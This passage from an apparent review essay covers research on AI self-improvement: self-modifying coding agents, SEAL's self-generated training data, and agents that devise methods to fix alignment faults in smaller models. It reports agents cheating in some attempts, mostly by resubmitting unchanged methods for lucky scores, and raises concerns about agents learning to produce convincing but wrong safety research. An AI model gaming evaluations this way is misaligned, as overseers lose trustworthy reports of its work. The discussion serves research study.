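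Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the agents got better at improving themselves. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, even after better agents had emerged. Scores rose at first, then levelled off well below those of the full system. This comparison is better evidence of improvement in the third sense than a rising score alone, although runs this long are expensive to repeat.

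The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to favour a lucky agent, and this may also have inflated the 50.0% score on SWE-bench Verified.

That benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has problems. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of its problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026 on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Memory of the answers can't explain the whole improvement, because the model was the same at the start and the end, though better tools might have helped it use what it remembered. Reassuringly, the agent developed on SWE-bench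 Verified also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score.

Like EURISKO, the program had parts it could not edit, which were its rules for choosing and archiving agents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents can edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a measure of an agent's whole line of descendants. This makes sense because an agent that is good at coding may still be poor at producing better agents.

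### Material for its own training

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, went beyond instructions and tools and changed the model's weights. Their system, SEAL, has a model write its own training material. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to learn facts from short passages and then answer questions without seeing them:

1. The model read a passage and wrote several lists of statements that followed from it.
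2. For each list, a fixed training procedure produced a copy of the model with slightly different weights.
3. Each copy answered questions about the passage.
4. Training then made the original model more likely to write lists like the one that had produced the best copy.

The table shows the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly after training on one passage at a time, or on 200 together.

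| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's lists, before SEAL | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's lists, after SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The score rose from 39.7% to 47.0% because the model wrote better material for its own training, so it had become better at improving itself. It did this without an explanation of why some lists worked better than others. Part of what it learned was fairly simple, since its lists became more detailed, and asking for longer lists also raised the score. But SEAL still raised the score by a similar amount when the prompt asked for longer lists from the start.

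This experiment concerned facts, which are already explicit when listed, but a second one concerned a skill. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, had to solve grid puzzles in which a few examples show how one pattern turns into another. SEAL chose how to make extra examples, such as by rotating or flipping the grids, and picked settings like the learning rate, without writing down the rule behind a puzzle. After it learned to make these choices, 72.5% of its attempts produced a model that solved the puzzle, compared with 20% before. Given the examples without training on them, the model solved no puzzles.

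The test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right training. With settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight. The experiment is small, but it is direct evidence against the premise that a program can improve only what it explicitly represents. SEAL represented the examples and the training settings, while the ability to solve the puzzle developed in the weights.

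SEAL depended on tasks whose results could be scored. Each passage came with questions and known answers, and each puzzle had a known solution. SEAL also had no protection against forgetting, and the model gradually got worse at questions about earlier passages as it learned from new ones.

In principle, a model could write any program to change itself. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, points out that in both projects the model could produce only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then used to update its weights.

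### Agents that devise training methods

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents much more freedom to decide how to train a model. Each team of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct one fault in a small open model. The ten faults included deception, making claims that a source does not support, and sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

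Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then wrote a short paper setting out a method before testing it. Each method could include about half an hour of training. A separate program scored the resulting model on several benchmarks, whose questions the agents never saw. Other programs checked that the code matched the paper and that the method did not copy answers from a stronger model.

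For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a model's honesty score rose from 60% to 70%, for example, the method had achieved a quarter of the possible improvement. The program combined the benchmark results using a geometric mean. Results of 0.36 and 0.04 give √(0.36 × 0.04) = 0.12, compared with an ordinary average of 0.20. If a method failed to improve just one benchmark, its overall score was zero, which encouraged agents to look for changes that worked broadly.

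The agents wrote down a definition of the fault, a way to construct training examples, and the training objective and settings. They did not have to write down which weights caused the fault or how the corrected model would recognise a mistaken belief; they left that to training. Of the methods for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own answers in which it had not given in to the user. The model could evidently behave well some of the time, and training made it do so more often. Michie's clones improved on people in a similar way.

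Some methods for resisting harmful requests used a description of the model's inner workings. They edited a pattern of internal activity that researchers had already linked to refusal. A system can use such a description when one exists, but most of the methods worked without one.

For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents did not know about. The methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and reduced nearly all the faults in simulated conversations. But when agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. If a performance measure covers too little of a skill, training may improve only the part it measures.

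Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for every fault, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, since the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Starting from a researcher's idea did not help the agents. Their success probably came more from frequent scores than from unusually good judgement about what to try first.

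The main experiments were not strictly self-improvement, because a large model was correcting much smaller ones. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and brought the model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Claude Sonnet 5 was optimizing for this score, so the 65% may partly reflect a good fit to the test. Still, a metalevel seems able to improve a somewhat more capable object level, which would be surprising if it first had to describe everything the object level could do.

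The agents sometimes tried to raise their scores without improving the model. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better result by chance.

### Research without a score

Chen and colleagues chose faults that benchmarks could already measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, reports on agents that had no such measure. For each of two unpublished research papers, the agents, which also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, received the central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Both times, they did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the question, and the paper's own authors, who graded the work, rejected the results. GPT-5.6 Sol did similarly on one of the papers.

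The same model did well in one study and badly in the other, so the difference must lie at least partly in the tasks. Of the three things a learner needs, the agents that did badly had plenty to vary, but they got no feedback on whether an experiment had brought them closer to an answer. Without it, they could hardly work out which of their decisions had been mistakes, which is why McCarthy had asked for some idea of partial success. Chen's agents received a new score after every method, while these agents received grades only at the end.

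Some research judgement can be measured, because a researcher who predicts that an experiment will work can run it and find out. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast experimental results, so that agents can try the most promising ideas first. The model could learn from past experiments even if no researcher could explain how to spot a promising idea.

Judgments about whether a question is worth asking, or whether the evidence answers it, are harder to score. People can grade them, but slowly, and the grades may be wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some AI safety research could look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. If agents learned from grades like these, they might learn to write convincing papers instead of correct ones.

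There are possible explanations other than a missing measure, and two papers are a very small sample. The authors may have judged the agents' work too harshly because it differed from their own. Answering the questions may also have been harder than correcting a familiar fault. Chen's agents could draw on a large literature about each fault. In one comparison, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7% without the initial literature review, although the researchers ran each version only once. Six days also leaves little time to recover from a long experiment that fails.

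Researchers could test the explanation by having a paper's authors grade the agents' work every day and share each grade with the agents. If the agents then made good progress, the lack of a measure would have been a large part of the problem. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because six grades are far fewer than the 150 or so scores that Chen's agents had.

Dreyfus thought experts could not reduce skills like research judgement to rules, so his followers would expect the agents' failure. But good engineering also takes skill that nobody has fully written down, and the agents managed the engineering without help. An engineer can quickly see whether a program works by running it, whereas a researcher may wait months to learn that she was asking the wrong question.
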